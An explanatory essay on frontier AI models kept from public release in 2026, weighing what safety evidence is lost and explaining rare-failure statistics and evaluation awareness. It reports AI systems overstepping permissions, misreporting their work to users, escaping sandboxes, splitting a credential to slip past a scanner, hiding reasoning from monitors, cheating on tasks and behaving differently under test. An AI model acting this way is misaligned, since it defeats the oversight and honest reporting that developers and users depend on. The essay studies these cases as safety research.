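# Safety evidence lost when frontier AI models are not publicly deployed

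## What it means to keep a frontier model internal

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These companies have usually tested a new model for some months and then sold access to it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their strongest models or opened them only to selected users, and by November some of their staff were asking whether the next ones should be released to the public at all.

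When a company keeps a frontier model internal, its staff still use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Outsiders cannot misuse the model, copy it by querying it, or find its flaws. Public use produces a good deal of safety evidence, meaning observations that should change an estimate of how much harm a model does or could do. Examples include a stranger's report of a way around a safeguard, a pattern of misuse in live traffic, and a study by an independent academic. How much of this evidence is lost depends on what the company withholds and from whom.

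### From a trained model to a public one

Development begins with pretraining, in which the company trains a model on a very large body of data to give it basic capabilities. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. In post-training, engineers shape the model's behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for passing tests. They also train it to refuse certain requests. The company then measures what the model can do and tries to make it misbehave (red-teaming).

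Internal use often starts before a model is finished, since staff may use an early version while colleagues are still training a later one. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, says that major models stay internal for months and supports this because companies use the time for safety tests and refinement. Because every frontier model is internal for a while, the term "withheld model" is more useful if it covers only a finished frontier model that the company uses itself, or shares with a chosen group, but does not offer to the public.

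Some safeguards are part of the model, such as the training that makes it refuse requests. Others are outside it, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and rules about who may hold an account. A company can loosen or tighten these outer safeguards for each group of users, so it can deploy the same weights in several ways at once.

### Internal, limited external and public deployment

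*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Only employees and, increasingly, the company's own automated agents can query the model. Stix and colleagues note that an internal system may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and that its most valuable use is AI research itself. The company keeps the logs and decides who reads them. In 2025 almost nothing was public about how companies supervised internal use. OpenAI has since given a partial description in *Path to Astra* (2026). By its own account, it uses classifiers that check a model's reasoning and actions during internal work and can stop what looks unauthorised.

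In a limited external deployment, the company gives the model to a chosen group of outsiders, such as partner firms, government testers and selected researchers. It can tie every logged request to an organisation. It often relaxes the safeguards for this group because they would block the work the group was chosen to do. OpenAI, for instance, runs the Daybreak Blue programme for defensive security work. When it published cyber test results for GPT-6 Astra, it noted that they reflected the capabilities available with Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration that ordinary customers receive.

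In public deployment, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive answers. The company keeps the weights and applies its full set of safeguards, and it may apply stricter ones to some accounts. OpenAI, for example, refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. The company also logs traffic from a large and varied group of users, most of whom it does not know. Publishing the weights is different because the company can then neither log use nor withdraw the model.

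Some arrangements fall between these categories. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as staff. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi welcomed the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but judged that the companies were giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised.

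The internal–public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one. It can be measured in capability or in months, and it can close on one measure but not the other. For example, a company may release a model to everyone after fifteen weeks but still block its cyber functions for all but a few users. That release closes the gap for someone writing an essay, but not for someone who wants to test what the model can do to a hospital's network.

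### Why a rival needs only the outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A rival can send the teacher many questions, collect the replies, and train its own model to produce similar ones. The replies contain much of what the teacher's developer paid to put into it, such as worked solutions, working code, and ways of breaking a problem into steps. The rival needs only accounts to collect them, whereas stealing the model's weights requires breaking into a guarded computer system. Distillation without the owner's permission is called adversarial distillation, and the expected harm from it is the extraction risk. Public deployment exposes a model to this risk, internal deployment removes it almost entirely, and under limited external deployment it depends on the care and honesty of the chosen users. Providers also reduce it by hiding the model's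 protected reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes while working, which would make especially good training material.

### The record of 2026

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. In April it declined a general release and gave access to selected partners. The company had warned that Mythos was adept at finding software flaws, and the Associated Press (2026) reported official concern that malicious hackers could use that skill against critical computer networks. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei told a critic in October that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos-class models until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Preventing others from copying the model through distillation was not among his reasons. He said that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of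 a several-month model lead". He had reason to emphasise this loss, because he was defending the company by listing sacrifices it had made. Even so, his reasoning differs from that of a company that withholds a model to prevent copying, which does so to protect its lead.

Anthropic made the general release, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. The Next Web's timeline of the year describes it as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* records that Anthropic kept Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, from the public because of its cyber risk. The first public version came fifteen weeks after internal use began.

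The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June the US government issued an order that blocked foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. The Associated Press linked the order to the same fear of weaponised software flaws. The ban would also hinder foreign companies that wanted to distil the model, but the Associated Press account doesn't support reading that as the motive. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Much of the argument that followed the shutdown was about whether users could get around Fable's safeguards to reach the abilities that had kept Mythos 5 off the market. A week into the shutdown thezvi, in *AI #173*, doubted that any classifier could separate offensive from defensive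 security work without also crippling the model's ability to write code, and put the chance of the suspension ending by 1 July at slightly under 50%. Anthropic later restored access.

OpenAI followed in late June, announcing that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to a "small group of trusted partners" whom the Trump administration had approved. The company said it was acting at the government's request, did not want such a process to become the long-term default, and expected wider availability within weeks. It also said that although Sol did not cross its risk threshold, the model's abilities had jumped, and nobody could rule out unforeseen risks when users combined it with other tools. OpenAI's stated reasons were therefore government vetting and uncertainty about cyber risk, neither of which involves copying.

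In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI itself had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

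The document reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task, Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none, with cyber safeguards off for both. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, and they helped to justify a release it wanted to make. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the rollout began on 3 September. The public version restricted the advanced cyber functions, which a small group of testers received first. OpenAI's explanation does not mention distillation.

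OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it at the end of September because of how the model behaved. Hale (2026) reported the decision on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the American coverage, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions. It had tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation, and it was more inclined to mislead users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle, and Origo partly attributes these problems to that persistence.

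OpenAI's later releases affect how one counts withheld models. The company released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference that autumn. It then opened GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers through the API, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reported. OpenAI thus moved on to a newer public model without releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders know about the flaws that stopped its release only through what the company chose to tell journalists.

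### The debate of November and what followed

On 24 November Axios published the most detailed account so far of opinion inside Anthropic and OpenAI, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

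Their reasons were about control. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at earning its reward, and sometimes the easiest way to earn it is to cheat, including by getting past a safety restriction. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the sources said the most advanced internal models had begun to hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring it. According to Business Today's summary of the report, *'Stop training new models'*, one idea under discussion was to offer outsiders the benefits of such models through products for business, science and mathematics, while keeping the full capabilities internal.

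The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Mills gives no test scores. The public signs include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. But neither company denied that a gap existed. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face.

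Six days later Anthropic made part of this debate policy by pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report on Amodei's essay. The reason, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, was that safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones. Of these measures, only the release pause withholds existing models from the public. The pretraining delay postpones a model's creation, and the 14-day rule limits internal deployment, which release decisions do not affect. Amodei also called for a law requiring risk assessments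 of models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence in a statement published the same day.

The theft cited among the reasons for the training delay is theft of weights. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it was putting off pretraining to strengthen its protection against such theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares that disclosure with the later essay. It is scornful of the whole exercise because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the security work is done. It still accepts that some delay took place, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking any claim about a model that only its maker can query.

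### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Well before 2026, observers predicted that companies would withhold models for commercial reasons. *The Hidden AI Frontier* asked why a company with a model that speeds up AI research would sell that advantage to its competitors. Stix and colleagues likewise expected companies to cut back external deployment for competitive gain, and thought some systems might stay internal for as long as they were in use. Both predictions were inferred from incentives rather than company statements. The danger they describe also differs from distillation, because a rival that buys access to a strong research model benefits from using it even if it never trains anything on the answers.

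Anthropic regards distillation as a threat. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes channels for developers to report "model distillation attacks" to a designated government agency, and lists this beside measures to protect weights. But in the accounts of the 2026 cases, neither company nor any official cites distillation as a reason for holding a model back.

A company that says it is withholding a model out of caution may also want to keep rivals from copying it, and caution is easier to cite in public. What Anthropic and OpenAI did is better evidence than what they said, and it fits their stated reasons reasonably well. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay announcing its release pause, and OpenAI replaced a shelved model with one that any subscriber to its paid plans could query. Each public release gave rivals new outputs to train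 on. If preventing copying had been the deciding reason, the companies would also have had to withhold the models that behaved well.

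## The argument that developers learn about safety by releasing

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models internal. The main safety argument against this is that developers find out how a model fails by letting people use it. OpenAI calls the practice iterative deployment: the company releases a system, watches how people use it, and improves its safeguards in response. The argument has four premises:

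1. Public use reveals facts about a model's safety that the company's own testing misses.
2. No narrower access, whether internal or limited external, reveals those facts in time.
3. The facts change what developers, researchers or governments do.
4. Those changes are worth more than the harm that release causes, including the harm from rivals who copy the model.

All four conditions have to hold. A company could learn a great deal from releasing a model and still have been wrong to release it, if fifty careful testers would have taught it the same things or if criminals did more damage with the model than the lessons prevented.

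Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Comparing what a company's tests found before release with what users, attackers and academics found afterwards can show whether public use reveals new facts, but not whether a smaller group would have found the same flaws. Testing that requires comparing limited and public deployment of the same model and recording when each flaw came to light. To show that the facts change behaviour, someone has to trace a response, such as a patch, a new test or a regulation, to an observation. Whether release is worthwhile depends on an estimate of the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, and that estimate has to account for the harm a model can do while unreleased.

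### Lost, delayed and private evidence

Safety evidence is lost when a company withholds a model whose public deployment would have produced that evidence, and nobody learns the same fact another way in time to affect a decision. That decision might be how a developer trains its next model or what rule a government adopts. Learning the fact from a different model counts as another way. Nobody can list lost evidence item by item, so people can only estimate how much there is from what public use of earlier models revealed.

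Evidence is delayed if someone learns the fact later than public deployment would have allowed, but early enough to affect some decisions. The harm comes from bad decisions people make in the meantime. Evidence is private if the company knows the fact and outsiders do not. The company can then repair its own model, but outsiders cannot check the repair, and a rival whose model has the same flaw gets no warning. A company can keep quiet about a public model or publish what it learned from an internal one, so withholding a model does not by itself make evidence private.

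When a developer releases a model six months late, nearly all the safety evidence is delayed, because users find the same ways around the safeguards half a year later. If the company trains a successor with the same methods during those months, it may repeat flaws that the public would have caught. A few observations are lost because they depend on timing. For example, how fraudsters or teachers respond to a model far ahead of anything else on sale can be observed only while it is ahead.

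A company may instead train a smaller model on a withheld model's answers and release only the smaller one. Public use then reveals flaws the two models share, but not failures that depend on the larger model's abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from internal use. A model built to work alone for very long periods spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that limits what it can reach. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. Public use of a weaker substitute would have shown a model that stops when blocked. Evidence of the stronger model's own failures is therefore lost, or stays private if staff find it. This case is easy to misjudge because the company can cite millions of users even though none of them has used the withheld model.

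A company that opens a model to 50 vetted firms sees how the model behaves in ordinary professional work. Good vetting keeps out the people most likely to misuse the model, so it also removes most of the evidence about how they would do it. The company also misses effects on schools or courts, unless some of the firms work there. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long 2021 report on general-purpose models, conceded that a staged release might not show every use of a model. It also proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access if they share unflattering results. Such a board would widen the range of testers and make their findings less likely to stay private, but it still wouldn't admit fraudsters.

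Under this definition, no evidence is lost when a model is public, even if nobody outside the company sees its logs. Outsiders can query the model and publish what they find, but a pattern of misuse spread across thousands of accounts shows up only in the logs, and that evidence stays private unless the company discloses it. Releasing the model doesn't make this evidence public, but requiring companies to report what their logs contain could, for both released and withheld models.

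### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried to learn from a staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before lapsing into nonsense. In February 2019, the company withheld the full version, citing the danger of malicious use, and let selected news outlets try a demo. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that critics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

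OpenAI then published the model in four sizes over nine months. The smallest had 124 million parameters, or weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI wrote in its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Because OpenAI published the weights each time, it had no logs of how people used them.

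Four research organisations studied the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the full model before the full model was released. Cornell University, one of the four, tested whether readers believed machine-written news. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the samples. The result made the company more cautious. By November Cornell had scored credibility by model size, giving 6.07 out of 10 to the 355-million version, 6.72 to the 774-million version and 6.91 to the full model. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector caught about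 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for a detector used alone.

These findings are safety evidence, but most of the detailed ones came from partners, and some concerned a model that the public could not yet download. They therefore count against the premise that only wide access reveals such facts. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse when it watched public use, but it had no logs and could hardly have seen much. The company admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

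GPT-2 is also a weak test of whether evidence changes release decisions. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to publish the full model. Neither did, and OpenAI published it. Withholding the model offered limited protection, because more than five groups had already told the company that they had replicated GPT-2.

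Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating its own. On that view, GPT-2's staged release taught people more about release procedures than about the model. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute had used a staged release for its own language model, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Stability AI's staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion failed in 2022. The company first offered the model as a hosted service, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

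### Iterative deployment from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI could see much more of how people used its models once it stopped publishing weights. From June 2020 it sold access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an API. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the company's best early evidence for learning by deploying. OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and malware, but it caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

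These discoveries changed OpenAI's practices. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because it was worried about long propaganda articles. A pilot study showed that such limits barely affected rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. It also found that academic test sets did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built its own classifiers and used them to filter the training data for later models.

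The same record is much weaker support for the claim that access has to be public. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and for most of the period developers had to join a waitlist, which OpenAI ended shortly before publishing the lessons. Hundreds of bad actors evidently got in anyway. Limited access with loose vetting can therefore reveal a good deal of misuse, though admitting many strangers from a waitlist is closer to public deployment than giving access to 50 chosen firms. OpenAI also said in a footnote that the approach might not suit every AI system.

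By February 2023 the practice had become a strategy for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing less powerful versions first, to avoid having only one chance to get the technology right and to give institutions time to adapt while the stakes were low. The company said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if empowering malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race came to outweigh the benefits. This condition restates the fourth premise. OpenAI did not mention distillation, but a rival that gains capability by copying would count as part of a race.

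OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, makes the most general statement of the argument. It contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, developers learn little from today's models and should treat them with great caution, as OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2. If AGI is one point in a series of steadily better systems, people learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Even so, OpenAI said it might limit riskier models to trusted users, or release technologies that a model had developed without releasing the model itself. Staff were discussing a version of the latter option in November 2026.

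Miles Brundage, first author on the 2022 lessons and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to this account of GPT-2. In remarks that Nolan reported, he said the company had already practiced iterative deployment by releasing the model in increments and sharing the lessons at each step. He was more worried that the new account treated caution as alarmism unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". Brundage was defending releases that respond to evidence and objecting to a company that keeps shipping until the evidence is overwhelming.

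Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and that OpenAI's next systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. If they do, lessons from the public model may not apply to its successor. This weakens the case for learning from releases in general, but it is also a reason not to withhold models for long, because skipping several releases makes the next public model differ more from the last. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, called iterative deployment "reckless experimenting on the public".

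In July 2026 OpenAI used the term "iterative deployment" for giving a limited group of staff access to a long-running model, with no public release. The model was told to post some results only on the company's internal Slack messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It escaped its sandbox and posted them there. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential it should not have been using, and it split the credential into pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access.

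This episode supports the claim that use reveals problems that tests miss, and it clearly shows how a discovery led to a repair. It also shows that internal deployment can be enough to reveal some failures, particularly those that arise from the model's own persistence without a malicious user. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access, but only its own staff could confirm that. In the same month, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

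### Building straight to superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, chose the opposite plan when he founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company called itself the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product," a safe AI far more capable than people. It planned to release nothing before that product, so it would give up whatever it could learn from public use of weaker systems.

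In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a straight shot was still the plan. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He said that a company outside the market avoids the difficult trade-offs that competition forces on it, but that there is also value in letting the world see powerful AI, because reading an essay about a system does not compare with watching it work. He had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and expected governments and rival companies to take safety more seriously once AI visibly became powerful. He also said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first.

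OpenAI releases models to find their faults, whereas Sutskever wants release to help people understand what is coming and act on it. His argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, and releasing a model would still serve his purpose if it behaved perfectly in public. Limited access is poorly suited to that purpose, because 50 firms cannot show a whole society what a system is like.

Patel argued by analogy that releasing models helps developers find faults. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. The comparison applies to failures that people can still correct afterward. After an air crash, engineers can study the wreckage and change the design. Releasing a model that could cause irreversible damage on a large scale would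 not offer that chance. The dispute between the two plans is largely about how soon models will reach that point.

### METR's argument that harm can precede release

Neither plan addresses what a model does while its developer keeps it unreleased. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, took up this question in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, company safety policies focused on testing models before public deployment, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. METR argued that this works for products that mainly endanger their customers, but that a powerful model can harm people who never use it. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Some of these harms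 could occur during training.

The argument bears mainly on the premise that the benefits of release exceed its harms. Anyone who treats an unreleased model as harmless overstates the added harm of releasing it, because some of the danger exists either way. But METR's point does not make release the better choice. Theft and internal misuse remain possible after a public launch, so they affect the comparison only if release makes them more or less likely. METR also noted that a company can stop customers' misuse by taking a model off its API, while the risk of theft remains for as long as the company holds the weights. Closing the API also prevents further extraction, but a rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

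METR's proposed remedies were earlier tests for dangerous capabilities, stronger security and monitoring inside the company, and disclosure of what a company's models can do and how it controls them. Disclosure matters for the premise that nothing short of public release will do, because it would give outsiders some of the evidence without the model. METR gave the example of an image generator without safeguards. People who know that it can produce convincing photographs of anything can learn to distrust photographs. Sutskever's remarks suggest that disclosure has a limit, since he doubts that a description can make people grasp what a system is like. METR also acknowledged that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft.

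## Why rare failures appear only at large scale

The case for learning by releasing assumes that public use reveals flaws a company's own tests miss. It might, partly because the public uses a model far more than any company tests it. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not come up in a test of 100,000, but it will happen almost every day once millions of people use the model daily.

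### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a company runs n independent test conversations, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the company sees none, it can set an upper limit on p by finding the value that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time. By convention, it treats anything higher as ruled out. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on the failure rate the rule of three.

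A company that sees no failure in 100,000 test conversations can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 in 100,000, but not lower ones. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million. The chance of at least one failure in the test is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or just under 10%. If people then hold 100 million conversations a day with the model, it will fail about 100 times a day, and the first failure will probably come within 15 minutes.

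If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a company needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 100 million conversations a day, public use reaches that number in about 43 minutes. A limited external deployment to 10,000 people who each hold ten conversations a day would take a month.

Someone also has to notice the failure when it happens. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, audited about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. It assumed that the audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, a clean audit ruled out rates above 2.9 in 100,000. This more realistic bound was about seven times weaker than the 0.4 in 100,000 given by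 the rule of three.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent random draws. 100,000 prompts generated from 200 templates provide much less information than 100,000 unrelated conversations. Deliberate attacks are not random draws, because attackers search for inputs that make the model fail. Tests also miss some common failures, such as the flattery that appeared in ordinary conversations with the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

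### Why more testing does not close the gap

Running more tests may not reveal these failures, even though a company that answers 100 million conversations a day can afford to run three million more as tests. The 3/n bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Test authors write down situations they have thought of or pick difficult cases from the past, so a test of any size can miss a failure that depends on something no author imagined.

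Difficult cases from the past are also a poor guide to how often a model will fail. OpenAI tests new models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and reports the results at launch. Williams and colleagues checked whether those results predicted changes in real use. They looked at kinds of forbidden content whose rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The difficult prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

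Models can also recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

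Training can make a model more likely to reason about being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experimental training run from the development of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya discussed it again in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment research blog. During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests, so the model had not simply memorised them. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

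Newer models voice awareness of being evaluated at higher rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo, which tested a near-final version of the model for deception and sabotage. Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo had reached a similar judgement about an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

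Anthropic uses a stricter measure, so its figures are not comparable with Apollo's. It uses interpretability tools to examine a model's internal state and counts only cases in which recognising a test affected the model's choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting the direction or size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, because readers therefore cannot tell how far to discount the safety results.

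It is hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse when it believes it is being tested. The usual fear is that it behaves well only when it believes someone is checking, and one small experiment gives this some support. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days on a single environment and calls it very tentative.

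OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern in a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. The study compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly matching cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models voiced awareness of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. But when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it tended to dismiss the warning, and success fell to 22.8%.

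Some research finds that evaluation awareness has little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which only five of 25 models had a gap above 1% between how often they complied with requests when observed and when unobserved. It also cites work in which voiced awareness had limited influence on behaviour. Even if these results hold for current models, voiced awareness may be an unreliable measure because a model can recognise a test without writing so, a problem studied in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). One scenario that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined tempted o3 to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They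 could not tell whether the model had learned to behave or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

A larger test reduces only the error that comes from chance. If a model behaves differently because it recognises the test, three million test conversations give a precise estimate of its failure rate under testing rather than in real use. To get around these limits, developers have tried getting more information from each test prompt and replacing test prompts with real conversations.

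### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so one safe answer does not show that the query is harmless. The model might give a dangerous answer the next time, or the thousandth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, therefore defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by asking the same query many times or, for a specific sentence, calculate it directly from the model's own probabilities. A test in which nothing went wrong then yields a range of small probabilities instead of only zeros.

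Most of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries most likely to elicit a failure, and the worst of 100,000 queries will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that this increase with scale follows a regular pattern. They convert each query's probability p of eliciting the failure into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to the larger number of queries expected in deployment.

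Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 queries has a probability of 10^−2.25, or about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50. The company can use this method to forecast a serious failure it has not yet seen.

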